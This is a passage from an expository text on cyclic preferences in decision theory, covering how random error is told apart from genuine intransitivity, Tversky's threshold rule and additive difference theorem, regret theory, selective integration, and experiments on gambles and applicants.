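Collecting more votes on each pair provides another check. The table gives the chance that the majority choices on three pairs form a cycle.

| Source of the votes | 1 vote per pair | 5 votes per pair | 25 votes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy judge who is right 70% of the time | 21% | 14% | 2% |
| Three equal groups with rankings ABC, BCA and CAB | 33% | 50% | 88% |
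| Person whose threshold rule gives a cycle, with 10% slips | 73% | 97% | nearly 100% |

A majority of five votes from the noisy judge is right 84 per cent of the time, so her cycle rate is 0.84 × 0.16, or about 14 per cent. With 25 votes the majority is right 98 per cent of the time and cycles almost disappear. In the other two rows of the table, the underlying majorities form a cycle, so extra votes make it more likely to appear.

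The figures for the three groups apply when each vote comes from a different, randomly chosen person. If the same people vote on all three pairs, the rates are 0, 37 and 88 per cent. The first rate is zero because one person with coherent preferences can't produce a cycle.

A falling rate does not prove that error is the only source of cycles, because pooled votes can contain a cycle by chance even when the population's majorities fit a ranking. If 60 per cent of people have the ranking ABC and 20 per cent have each of the other two, the rate is 28 per cent with one or five votes per pair and 15 per cent with 25. It approaches zero as the number of votes grows, even though nobody has made an error. A rate that rises well above 50 per cent is more informative, because it exceeds the limit for any judge who satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and errs independently.

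### Whether the direction of the cycles matters

Some researchers have argued that random error should produce a cycle and its reverse equally often, so an excess of one is evidence of real cyclic preferences. They used this argument to test regret theory, which assumes that people choose partly to avoid regretting what they might have won, and which predicts one cycle but not its reverse. Birnbaum and Schmidt note that several experiments found the predicted cycle more often, but that researchers still dispute whether response errors could explain the difference.

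Whether error produces both directions equally often depends on the kind of error. If the votes are independent, the ratio between the chances of the two cycles is

$$\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)\,P(B \text{ over } C)\,P(C \text{ over } A)}{P(B \text{ over } A)\,P(C \text{ over } B)\,P(A \text{ over } C)}$$

The ratio of a cycle's probability to that of its reverse is the product of the odds round the cycle, which is always 1 under the Bradley-Terry model. A judge who ranks A above B above C, and follows that ranking 90 per cent of the time on every pair, has odds of 9 for choosing A over B, 9 for B over C and 1/9 for C over A, which multiply to 9. She produces this cycle 8.1 per cent of the time, because it takes one error, and the reverse 0.9 per cent of the time, because it takes two. A higher frequency of one cycle than its reverse is therefore evidence against Bradley-Terry errors, but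 not against random error in general.

Even for Bradley-Terry errors, the test applies only to single votes. With three options whose neighbouring scores are 1 apart and five votes on each pair, a cycle in the majority choices that requires two wrong majorities is about 1.4 times as likely as one that requires only one.

Equal numbers of cycles in each direction don't prove that random error is the cause either. If half the people in a study follow a threshold rule that produces one cycle and the other half follow a rule that produces the reverse, the two directions will be equally common even though everyone's preferences are cyclic.

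### Tests for lack of fit

A count of intransitive triples uses only the winner of each pair, while lack-of-fit tests also use the size of the win. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops such a test for judges who state how strongly they prefer one option to another. The test fits a score to each option and measures the gap between each pair's average stated preference and the difference in their scores. It then adds up the squared gaps, weighting each by the number of times the pair was compared.

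They compared the two approaches in a simulation with 30 options, ten comparisons per pair and two real cycles that shared a pair. Their test detected the problem 82 per cent of the time, compared with only 8 per cent for counting cycles. Thirty options form 4,060 triples, so chance cycles can easily hide a few real ones.

Pairs with little data can also weaken the lack-of-fit test. In another simulation, most pairs had at most five comparisons. The test detected a cycle 11 per cent of the time using all the pairs, and 68 per cent of the time using only those with at least ten comparisons.

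For ordinary votes, an analyst can replace the stated strengths with each option's share of the votes, and the score differences with the shares that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Singh and Davidov report that this worked in preliminary trials, but they consider it a stopgap because it does not fully account for answers that are only wins or losses. They say that finding a better test for such data is an open problem.

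A poor fit alone does not prove that there is a cycle. Given enough votes, a judge with the same error rate on every pair will fail the Bradley-Terry version of the test, even though her errors are purely random. The size of the misfit therefore matters. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits preferences into a part that scores can explain and a circular part. Suppose the scores put A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1, and A ahead of C by 2. The circular part adds the same amount to A over B, to B over C and to C over A, so the preferences become cyclic only if that amount is larger than 2.

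Preferences may pass a test of transitivity simply because there are too few votes to detect a violation, so passing is not evidence that they are transitive. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) therefore starts by assuming that weak stochastic transitivity fails somewhere, and rejects that assumption only if the votes in every triple contradict it strongly enough. With 100 votes per pair and the apparent ranking ABC, A must win at least 61 of its 100 comparisons with C to meet the usual 5 per cent standard. Three votes per pair are too few, even if they are unanimous.

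In Toyoda's simulations, with 100 to 900 votes per pair, the test wrongly confirmed transitivity about 5 per cent of the time in the hardest case, where two of the pairs were exactly tied. An earlier test that assumes no pairs are tied made this mistake far more often. However, Toyoda's test requires the same number of independent votes on every pair, a condition that comparison data rarely meet.

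### When the procedure gives the wrong answer

Near-ties are the most common difficulty. If a judge is right only 52 per cent of the time, her cycle rate is about 24 per cent with 25 votes per pair and about 9 per cent with 1,001. Because the rate falls so slowly, random error can be mistaken for a real cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that standard tests of weak stochastic transitivity can raise false alarms very often in small samples when choices are close to even. They also criticize experiments that force people to choose, since someone who is indifferent has no way to say so.

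A very high error rate may mean that the judge's preferences are changing. The adviser who prefers a different meeting place on each teaching day would reverse her choice 44 per cent of the time if the student asked on randomly chosen days. Under the procedure, this would imply an error rate of one third and cycles in 22 per cent of triples, not far below her true rate of 33 per cent. With 25 votes per pair the difference would be obvious, because a noisy judge with that error rate would produce cycles 4 per cent of the time and the adviser 88 per cent. Sopher and Gigliotti attributed all cycles to error in one study, but this required error rates above 25 per cent, which Regenwetter and colleagues regard as a weakness of the explanation.

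A single average error rate can also mislead if some pairs are harder than others. A judge who tosses a coin between A and C but never errs on the other two pairs has an average reversal rate of 17 per cent, so the shortcut predicts a cycle rate of 8 per cent when the true rate is 50 per cent. For a Bradley-Terry judge, the shortcut overestimates the cycle rate. If neighbouring scores are 3 apart, it predicts 3 per cent when the true rate is 0.4 per cent. Estimating a separate rate for each pair, as Birnbaum and Schmidt did, avoids both mistakes but requires more repeated votes. Error rates are likely to differ between pairs in practice. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which uses language models as judges, acknowledges that their error rates vary with the difficulty of the question.

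People who remember their earlier answers may repeat them, mistakes included. Suppose a judge errs 10 per cent of the time but remembers and repeats half of her answers. She reverses only 9 per cent of her choices instead of 18. An experimenter who estimates her error rate from those reversals will predict a cycle rate of 4.5 per cent, half the rate that error actually produces, so cycles caused by error will look real. Experimenters reduce this problem by putting unrelated questions between the repeats. Birnbaum and Schmidt's students reversed 11.5 per cent of their choices within a session and 14.4 per cent between two sessions separated by about 20 minutes of other tasks. Memory may explain the difference, though some students may also have changed their minds.

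The procedure can't detect a mistake that a judge makes every time. Suppose a judge always picks whichever option comes first, and the experimenter always shows A before B, B before C and C before A. The judge will produce the same cycle on every round with no reversals, just as someone with a strict cyclic preference would. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that language models with a strong bias towards one position were more likely to have cyclic preferences.

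Swapping the positions exposes this bias because the judge then reverses every answer, whereas independent errors can't produce a reversal rate above 50 per cent. Swapping them does not reveal the mistake if she misreads the same detail wherever it appears. An experimenter can find that kind of mistake only by changing how the options are described or asking her to explain her choice.

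## How comparing options attribute by attribute makes one person's choices cyclic

A judge can repeat the same cycle every time without misreading anything, because some ways of comparing options produce cycles by themselves. The threshold rule that Tversky illustrated with job applicants is the best-known example. Suppose an employer has three applicants:

| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
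|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 6 |
| B | 103 | 4 |
| C | 106 | 2 |

An employer chooses the more experienced of two applicants unless their IQs differ by more than 3 points, in which case he chooses the one with the higher IQ. A and B are 3 points apart, as are B and C, so he prefers A to B and B to C for their experience. But A and C are 6 points apart, so he prefers C to A for its higher IQ, which completes the cycle.

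If he compares two applicants and then compares the winner with the third, the applicant he considers last gets the job. He hires C if he starts with A and B, A if he starts with B and C, and B if he starts with A and C. Tversky considered this dependence on order undesirable in any decision rule.

### Why unreliable scores invite a threshold

The employer has a good reason not to trust small gaps in IQ scores. Suppose the measurement error in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, and he knows nothing else about the applicants' intelligence. An applicant who scores 3 points higher than another has about a 76 per cent chance of being the brighter of the two. With a 6-point lead, the chance is about 92 per cent. The employer simplifies by ignoring the 3-point lead and treating the 6-point lead as decisive.

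The simplification causes a cycle because two gaps that are each too small to count can add up to one that does. A and B can be too close to call, and so can B and C, while A and C differ by enough to count. This couldn't happen with exact ties, because if A and C were both exactly as bright as B, they would be exactly as bright as each other. Mathematicians call an ordering that ignores gaps below a threshold a semiorder, which is why the rule's formal name is a lexicographic semiorder.

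The employer's choices among these applicants form a cycle only at some thresholds. If he ignored only IQ gaps of less than 3 points, IQ would decide every pair and he would rank them C, B, A. If he ignored gaps of up to 6 points, experience would decide every pair and he would rank them A, B, C.

He could also avoid cycles by sorting applicants into fixed IQ bands, such as 100 to 104 and 105 to 109, and comparing experience only within a band. A and B would share a band and C would be in the next one, which gives the ranking C, A, B. An applicant's band doesn't depend on the rival, so his choices can't form a cycle. The disadvantage is that he would treat 104 and 105 as different but 100 and 104 as equal.

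A strict lexicographic rule has no threshold and is always transitive. It works like alphabetical order, with IQ deciding whenever the scores differ at all and experience breaking only exact ties. Suppose X beats Y and Y beats Z. Then X's IQ is at least as high as Y's, and Y's is at least as high as Z's. If either gap is above zero, X beats Z on IQ. If both are zero, X has more experience than Y, who has more than Z, so X beats Z on experience. The cycles therefore come from ignoring small differences, not from putting one attribute ahead of another.

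People can apply thresholds to prices too. Tversky describes a buyer who plans to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. He adds power steering for $78 because the extra cost seems negligible, then a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, and continues until the price is $2,593. He may then prefer the simplest car, because he would not pay $504 for all the extras together. Many buyers would never notice this cycle, since they don't go back to an option they have rejected. A learner that sees only comparisons between similar options would also miss it, because it never sees the simplest car compared with the most expensive one.

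### How many cycles a threshold rule produces

The applicants above form a cycle because their experience falls as their IQ rises, in steps that suit the threshold. Options that nobody has arranged in this way produce fewer cycles. Suppose the most important attribute is spread evenly over some range, and the threshold is a share $t$ of that range. Three randomly chosen options form a cycle only if both neighbouring gaps are within the threshold, the gap between the outer two exceeds it, and the other attribute runs in the opposite order. If the other attribute always runs in the opposite order, the expected share of intransitive triples is

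$$\begin{cases} t^2(3-4t) & t \le \tfrac12 \\ (1-t)^2(4t-1) & t \ge \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

The share of cyclic triples peaks at 25 per cent, when the threshold is half the range. When the threshold is 0.8 of the range, the share is 8.8 per cent, the figure for the employer who never errs. If the two attributes are unrelated, only one triple in six has the required order, so the peak is about 4 per cent. A noisy judge who is right 95 per cent of the time would produce slightly more cycles. This fits Tversky's conclusion that an experimenter who picks options without a model to guide the choice is unlikely to detect consistent cycles.

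### Adding up differences

Someone who uses a threshold rule sometimes ignores an attribute completely. Tversky's additive difference model covers people who may take every attribute into account. They compare two options on each attribute, convert each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add up the results. They prefer $x$ to $y$ if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i\big(u_i(x_i) - u_i(y_i)\big) > 0$$

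Here $x_i$ is the value of option $x$ on attribute $i$, and $u_i$ turns it into a subjective value. The difference function $\phi_i$ determines how much a gap on that attribute counts. It is continuous, increases with the gap, and gives equal leads and deficits opposite values, so $\phi_i(-\delta) = -\phi_i(\delta)$.

Tversky gave several reasons why people might compare options attribute by attribute instead of working out a total value for each. Comparing two candidates' intelligence is easier than judging the combined effect of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability. Differences of similar size can also cancel out. Someone choosing between two houses may feel that one's better style makes up for the other's better location, and then only has to decide whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

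He also expected the order of information to matter. Voters who hear each candidate's whole programme in turn are more likely to form an overall value for each candidate. Voters who hear all the candidates on one issue before the next are more likely to compare them issue by issue. People may compare this way even when a simple total gives the right answer. Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) found this in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, where they asked participants which of two series of numbers had the larger sum.

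Suppose a traveller rates three hotels for quiet and location. When she compares two of them, she squares the difference in quiet, because a large gap bothers her far more than a small one, and leaves the difference in location unchanged.

| Hotel | Quiet | Location |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

She counts both attributes in every comparison. B is quieter than A by 1, which counts as 1 when squared, but A's location is better by 1.5, so she prefers A to B. C is quieter than B, and B's location is better, by the same amounts, so she prefers B to C. But C is quieter than A by 2, which counts as 4 when squared, while A's location is better by only 3, so she prefers C to A, which completes the cycle.

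If large gaps counted for less than in proportion to their size, the cycle could run the other way. Suppose the traveller takes the square root of differences in quiet, and location gets worse by 0.8 from one hotel to the next. She prefers B to A and C to B, because each gain in quiet counts as 1 and each loss in location as 0.8. But she prefers A to C, because the gain in quiet from A to C counts as only 1.41 and the loss in location as 1.6.

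### Tversky's theorem

Tversky proved exactly when the additive difference model is transitive. The answer depends on how many attributes vary between the options:

- With one attribute, preferences are always transitive.
- With two attributes, they are transitive if and only if the difference functions are the same apart from a change of units, so that $\phi_1(\delta) = \phi_2(t\delta)$ for some positive number $t$.
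- With three or more attributes, they are transitive if and only if every difference function is linear, so that $\phi_i(\delta) = t_i\delta$ for some positive number $t_i$.

With one attribute, the option with the higher value always wins, so choices cannot cycle. For two attributes, the proof uses ties. Suppose a lead of $a$ on the first attribute offsets a lead of $b$ on the second. Let X lead Y by $a$ on the first attribute and trail it by $b$ on the second, and let Y differ from Z in the same way. X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, so transitivity requires X to tie with Z. A lead of $2a$ must therefore offset a lead of $2b$. Repeating the argument with longer chains and smaller steps shows that the exchange rate between the attributes must be the same for gaps of every size.

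The rate at which the traveller trades quiet for location depends on the size of the difference. A lead of 1 in quiet offsets a lead of 1 in location, but a lead of 2 in quiet offsets a lead of 4 in location. If she squared the differences in both attributes, equal leads would offset each other. She would then always prefer the hotel with the higher total, and her preferences would be transitive even though neither function is linear.

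With three attributes, squaring everything no longer works. Suppose the options differ as follows:

| Comparison | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X ahead by 1 | equal | Y ahead by 1 | tie |
| Y against Z | equal | Y ahead by 1 | Z ahead by 1 | tie |
| X against Z | X ahead by 1 | X ahead by 1 | Z ahead by 2 | Z wins, 4 to 2 |

If X's lead over Y on attribute 1 and Y's lead over Z on attribute 2 each increase from 1 to 1.1, both ties become wins. X then beats Y and Y beats Z, but Z still beats X, by 4 to 2.42.

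The same comparisons explain the general result. The rule for two attributes applies to any pair of them, so with suitable units all the difference functions become a single function $\phi$. If the leads are $a$ and $b$ instead of 1 and 1, transitivity requires $\phi(a) + \phi(b) = \phi(a+b)$. A continuous function that satisfies this equation must be linear. When every $\phi_i$ is linear, the sum in the model equals a total for $x$ minus a total for $y$, so the person chooses as if she gave each option a single score.

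The theorem covers all the options that the scales allow, so if it rules out transitivity, there must be a cycle somewhere among them, but a particular set of options may not contain one. Tversky also considered a version in which the chance of choosing $x$ rises with the sum in the formula. With three or more attributes, a person without any cycles must then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 80 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time, violates this condition. Her majority choices rank these three options without a cycle, but if the model describes her, they must form a cycle in some other set of options.

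### The threshold rule as an extreme case

The employer's rule is the limit of a series of additive difference models. Suppose he counts an IQ gap of $\delta$ points as $(\delta/3.5)^k$ and each year of experience as 1. The table shows how the choices between the three applicants change as $k$ increases.

| $k$ | 3 IQ points count as | 6 IQ points count as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.7 | ranking A, B, C |
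| 3 | 0.63 | 5.0 | cycle |
| 10 | 0.21 | 219 | cycle |

Neighbouring applicants differ by two years of experience, and A and C by four. At $k = 1$ the function is linear, and experience outweighs IQ in every pair. By $k = 3$ the 6-point gap outweighs four years of experience, while each 3-point gap still counts for less than two years. With whole-number scores, the function approaches the threshold rule as $k$ grows further, because gaps of 3 points or less come to count for almost nothing and gaps of 4 or more come to outweigh any amount of experience.

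The employer's choices can therefore form a cycle without a sharp threshold. Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024) compared the two explanations in *Violations of transitive preference* and found that a simplified additive difference model fitted about a fifth of participants significantly better than a threshold model did.

### Choosing the option that wins on most attributes

Someone who ignores the size of differences altogether can also have cyclic preferences. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. He described each partner's intelligence, beauty and wealth.

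| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | A | B | C |
| Beauty | B | C | A |
| Wealth | C | A | B |

A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and beauty, and C beats A on beauty and wealth. A student who always chose the partner who was better on two of the three attributes would therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. The attributes act like three voters with different rankings. Seventeen of the 62 students, or 27 per cent, made these three choices.

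If all the students had tossed coins, about 16 would have produced a cycle, but only about eight of those cycles would have run in this direction. The direction of the cycles therefore supports May's explanation better than their number does. May did not let students report indifference, so some of the 17 may have been nearly indifferent. He concluded that utility theory cannot represent people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately, because it requires transitivity.

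May arranged the attributes so that the rule would produce a cycle. If the rankings on each attribute were random and independent of the others, a judge who followed the rule perfectly would make only one triple in 18, or 5.6 per cent, intransitive.

The rate changes quickly if the judge sometimes misperceives which option is better on an attribute. The table assumes three attributes and independent mistakes in every comparison.

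| Attributes perceived correctly | Cycle rate for May's partners | Cycle rate for random options |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 75% | 9% |
| 90% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |

Misjudging one attribute can reverse a two-to-one win and so break the cycle among May's partners. Among random options, such errors create more cycles than they remove, because most triples would otherwise fit a ranking. When a judge follows this rule imprecisely, some of her cycles therefore come from the rule and others from error.

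### How regret produces the opposite cycle

Regret theory applies attribute-by-attribute comparison to gambles, with possible outcomes of chance in place of attributes. For each outcome, the person compares what she would win with what the other gamble would have paid. She then weights these comparisons by the outcomes' probabilities and adds them up. Theorists usually assume that a large gap causes more regret than two smaller gaps that add up to it, so missing out on $10 feels more than twice as bad as missing out on $5.

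Suppose a single draw with three equally likely results decides what each of three tickets pays:

| Ticket | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | $15 | $10 |
| B | $15 | $10 | $20 |
| C | $10 | $20 | $15 |

Someone who follows May's rule prefers A to B, because A pays more in two of the three cases. A person who wants to avoid regret prefers B, because the prospect of missing out on $10 by taking A outweighs the two cases in which B would leave her $5 worse off. For the same reason she prefers C to B and A to C. All three tickets are worth $15 on average, yet both people have cyclic preferences, and their cycles run in opposite directions.

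Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, accept that the theory allows cycles in choices between pairs. Those choices don't settle what a person would choose from all three tickets at once, so they propose a generalization that covers larger sets. Under this generalization, someone with a cycle does not keep switching forever, and nobody can bankrupt her by repeatedly charging her to exchange one option for the next.

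### Why such comparisons can improve accuracy

Tversky doubted that cyclic preferences are necessarily irrational. He saw the threshold rule as an approximation that saves effort and usually comes close to a person's true preferences. A person who uses the rule assumes that nobody has designed the options to exploit it, but Tversky designed the options in his experiments to do so.

Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, argue that a decision process that produces cycles can be more accurate than one that weighs every value equally. In their model, selective integration, a person considers one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each option. For each attribute, she adds the higher value in full but only part of the lower one.

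They illustrate this with the nine numbers from the ticket table, used here as ratings of three holidays for weather, expense and culture. If the person compares A with B and discards half of the lower rating on each attribute, A gets 20 + 15 + 5 = 40 and B gets 7.5 + 5 + 20 = 32.5. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A by the same margin, although each holiday's ratings add up to 45. Discarding any fixed share of the lower ratings produces the same cycle, because the holiday rated higher on an attribute gains more than the actual difference.

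The advantage appears when noise affects the running totals. Tsetsos and colleagues call this late noise. In one of their simulations, the better option's values average 100 and the other's average 95, both with a standard deviation of 10. The person sees 12 pairs of values. The table gives the approximate chance of choosing the better option, first without late noise and then with noise of standard deviation 15 added to each total at every step.

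| Treatment of the lower value | No late noise | Late noise |
|---|---|---|
| Counted in full | 89% | 75% |
| Half discarded | 86% | 84% |

Without late noise, discarding information slightly lowers accuracy, because the worse option sometimes wins more of the pairs. But the better option usually wins more of them, so discounting the losing value in each pair normally pushes the totals further apart and makes late noise less likely to reverse their order. In the simulations, the discount that gave the most accurate choices grew as late noise increased.

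This argument depends on most of the noise arising after the person has perceived the values. If noise mainly distorts the values themselves, winning an attribute is weaker evidence that an option is better, and the best discount falls towards zero. Tsetsos and colleagues also assume that the brain can't just amplify both values. Amplifying them equally would widen the gap between the totals without discarding anything, and they concede that this could work better if it were strong enough. They consider it implausible because neural processing has limited capacity and uses energy.

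The benefit also depends on which options people face. If every rating for holiday B rises by 2, its total becomes 51, compared with A's 45. Someone who discards half of each lower rating still chooses A, by 40 to 36.5. Selective integration improves accuracy only if such cases are rare enough and the person wants to maximize the sum of the values.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust the discount to their own noise. In these experiments and in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, participants with noisier decisions discounted lower values more. The exact form of the discount is less certain. Tsetsos (2017), in *The Dynamics of Selective Integration during Rapid Experiential Decisions*, replaced the fixed share with one that depends on the values being compared, because the original model predicted a correlation between two biases that was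 absent from the data.

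## What experiments show about threshold rules in human choice

A threshold rule can produce cycles in a person's choices, but so can random error or a change in the person's ranking between answers. An experimenter has to rule out both before attributing a cycle to a threshold rule. Tversky ran two experiments with options designed to expose a threshold rule, and researchers have argued about the results ever since.

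### Gambles designed to produce a cycle

In one experiment, students chose between five gambles, each of which paid either a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The prize appeared as a number on a card, but the chance of winning appeared only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles differ by 1/24 in probability, which is hard to see, and by 25 cents in the prize, which is obvious. A student who ignored small differences in probability would therefore choose the gamble with the higher prize in each neighbouring pair. The discs for A and E look clearly different, so the same student would choose E over A.

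In a screening session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates compared each neighbouring pair, and A with E, three times. Eight passed because they chose the higher prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and chose E over A. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and compared every pair 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in.

Six of Tversky's eight participants had a cycle in their majority choices, always in the predicted direction. One student chose A over C 70 per cent of the time, C over E 80 per cent and E over A 75 per cent. Tversky's significance tests rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five people and the threshold rule for only one. But the rule was easier to satisfy than this comparison suggests, because the version he tested required only that people usually choose the higher prize in neighbouring pairs and E over A.

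In an interview afterwards, one participant described the rule almost exactly. He took the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. He didn't think this would make his choices intransitive, but he wasn't sure.

The result depended heavily on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave the same screening test to 36 other students, using three sets of gambles. Thirteen passed with the original set, six when the gaps in probability were twice as large, and eight when the gaps in the prize were 10 cents instead of 25. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would pass about 16 per cent of the time, equivalent to between five and six of the 36 students. Only the original set produced clearly more passes than that.

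### Choosing between college applicants

In the other experiment, 36 students chose which of two applicants they would admit to a college. A chart showed each applicant's percentile rank for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Applicants who ranked higher on intellectual ability always ranked lower on the other two. Tversky told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. These instructions come close to suggesting a threshold rule.

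Fifteen students passed a screening session that used ten applicants. From their answers, Tversky estimated the threshold below which each student ignored differences in ability, and then built each student a new set of five applicants. Neighbouring applicants differed in ability by less than the student's threshold, and those three or four places apart differed by more. About two weeks later, the students compared every pair in their new set three times.

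In the students' majority choices, 30.7 per cent of triples were intransitive. Tversky's fitted models predicted 19.9 per cent under weak stochastic transitivity and 30.2 per cent under the threshold rule. Since coin tosses would have made 25 per cent of triples intransitive, the direction of the choices is stronger evidence than the number of cycles. The students chose the less able of two neighbouring applicants 78 per cent of the time, but chose the least able applicant over the most able only 4 per cent of the time. One of the 15 students always chose the more able applicant.

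None of the students realized that their choices were intransitive, and a few denied that it was possible.

### What the selection of participants allows

Screening doesn't weaken the evidence about a particular person, because Tversky collected new choices from each person he selected. If people had passed the screening by luck, their cycles should have faded in the later sessions.

Because of the screening, the results don't give a rate for people in general. Five is 63 per cent of the eight gamblers but 28 per cent of the original 18, and nobody tested the ten who failed the screening. Passing also doesn't prove that someone has a cycle. A student with the coherent ranking E, A, B, C, D would pass, because she takes the higher prize in three neighbouring pairs and prefers E to A. Studies that report how many people met this criterion therefore overstate how many have cycles.

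### A faulty test and the possibility of changing rankings

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's significance test. With a valid test, they rejected weak stochastic transitivity for only one of the eight gamblers. Ranyard and colleagues repeated the analysis with more accurate methods and rejected it for three.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a different objection, that a person might have a coherent ranking at every moment but not always the same one, like the adviser with three meeting places. Tversky's participants answered over five weeks, so their tastes had time to change. A mixture of rankings can violate weak stochastic transitivity, but it must obey the triangle inequality, so the three shares round a cycle cannot add up to more than 2.

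One of Tversky's participants chose A over C, C over D and D over A, each 65 per cent of the time. Changing rankings could explain these shares, because they add up to 1.95 and any mixture of rankings allows a total of up to 2. The student with shares of 70, 80 and 75 per cent exceeds that limit with a total of 2.25, though chance could account for part of the excess. Regenwetter and colleagues found that changing rankings could explain the choices of at least six of the eight participants. According to Ranyard and colleagues, the explanation clearly failed for 9 per cent of participants across Tversky's study and two replications.

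A good fit does not show that these people's rankings changed. Five options can be ranked in 120 ways, and a model that can mix those rankings in any proportions fits many patterns, including those a mild threshold rule would produce.

### Larger samples without screening

Interest in the question revived in 2006, when Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic, a threshold rule meant to describe most people's choices between gambles. The rule ignores differences in probability below 10 percentage points, so it predicts that most people will have cyclic preferences among Tversky's gambles.

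Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007, *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*) gave those gambles to more than 1,400 people without screening them. Each person compared every pair twice, with the positions swapped, and the error rates were estimated from how often people reversed their choices. People saw the probabilities as numbers, pie charts, or both. The table compares the share who met Tversky's screening criterion with the estimated share whose preferences among A, C and E were truly cyclic.

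| Display and participants | People | Met the criterion | Truly cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, students | 417 | 8% | 5% |
| Numbers, prizes 100 times larger, students | 327 | 9% | 1% |
| Pie charts with numbers, students | 161 | 6% | 1.8% |
| Pie charts with numbers, recruited online | 139 | 19% | 1.1% |
| Pie charts only, students | 160 | 17% | 5.8% |
| Pie charts only, recruited online | 201 | 27% | 5.8% |

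When probabilities were shown as numbers, most people preferred the gamble with the better chance of winning, even in neighbouring pairs. The priority heuristic therefore does not describe the majority's choices. Cycles were more common when probabilities were shown only as pie charts, and the statistical test ruled out error as the only cause.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspect that those few people could not see the difference between similar pie charts and treated the chances as equal. They may then have weighed prizes against probabilities in the ordinary way. That would still be a threshold, but one set by the limits of perception instead of a decision to ignore small differences. This explanation cannot cover every case, because Budescu and Weiss had earlier found that four of 11 people who read the gambles as text on a screen met Tversky's criterion.

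The estimates in the last column may be too low for two reasons. First, A and C are two steps apart, as are C and E, so a person who ignores one step but notices two will choose by probability in all three pairs and have no cycle among them. Second, the calculation assumes that everyone has the same error rates. In the group of 417, five people repeated the predicted cycle in both rounds, which implies about nine people with cyclic preferences under that assumption. But one of Tversky's participants chose A over C 70 per cent of the time, C over E 60 per cent and E over A 85 per cent. Someone with those rates would repeat the cycle in both rounds only about 13 per cent of the time, so the five repeaters could come from as many as 39 such people, or 9 per cent of the group.

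### Testing threshold rules without looking for cycles

A threshold rule also restricts choices that don't form a cycle, so researchers can test it on those choices too. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, tested several of these restrictions. In one test, 242 students chose between a risky gamble, with a 90 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise $50, and a safe one, with an even chance of $51 or $50. He then made the risky gamble less attractive in two ways, first separately and then together.

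| Change | Chose the safe gamble |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Chance of $100 falls from 90% to 10% | 33% |
| Lower prize falls to $0 in the risky gamble and $10 in the safe one | 22% |
| Both | 79% |

Under any threshold rule, a student who takes the safe gamble after both changes must also take it after at least one of them alone. The share taking it after both changes could therefore be at most 33 + 22 = 55 per cent, even if students switched threshold rules between questions. The actual share was 79 per cent, which means that many students added up two disadvantages, neither of which was enough by itself to make them take the safe gamble.

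In another test, the 153 students chose between a gamble that paid $95 or $5 and one that paid $55 or $20, with the same chance of the higher prize in both. Someone who compares gambles one attribute at a time should ignore this chance because it does not differ. But as it rose from 1 to 99 per cent, the share who took the safer gamble fell from 83 to 17 per cent. This result also counts against an additive difference model that treats probability and prize as separate attributes, though not against regret theory, which weights each comparison of prizes by its probability.

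A third test checked whether an attribute that decides a choice still decides it when the other attributes change, as a threshold rule requires. Of 238 students, 119 gave identical answers in both rounds. Only 15 of these students matched any of 480 versions of the threshold rule, while 96 matched a model that weights prizes by their probabilities.

Birnbaum also tested for cycles directly by asking 266 students to choose between pairs of three gambles: a 70 per cent chance of $100, a 78 per cent chance of $50 and an 85 per cent chance of $25. He then repeated the test with nearly identical gambles. The priority heuristic predicts a cycle, but no student showed it in both tests. In another group of 242 students, who chose between similar gambles, 17 per cent did show the cycle, and Birnbaum found that random error could explain this. That conclusion is weaker because those students answered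 each question only once, so he had to infer the error rates from the pattern of answers, and one estimate was 24 per cent.

These results make it unlikely that most people use a pure threshold rule to choose between gambles. They are less informative about other kinds of options. Gamblers have an obvious reason to combine prize and probability, because a prize is worth more when it is more likely, but people comparing applicants on ability and social skills don't have that reason. None of these tests repeated the applicant study.

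### Lotteries with a high rate of cycles

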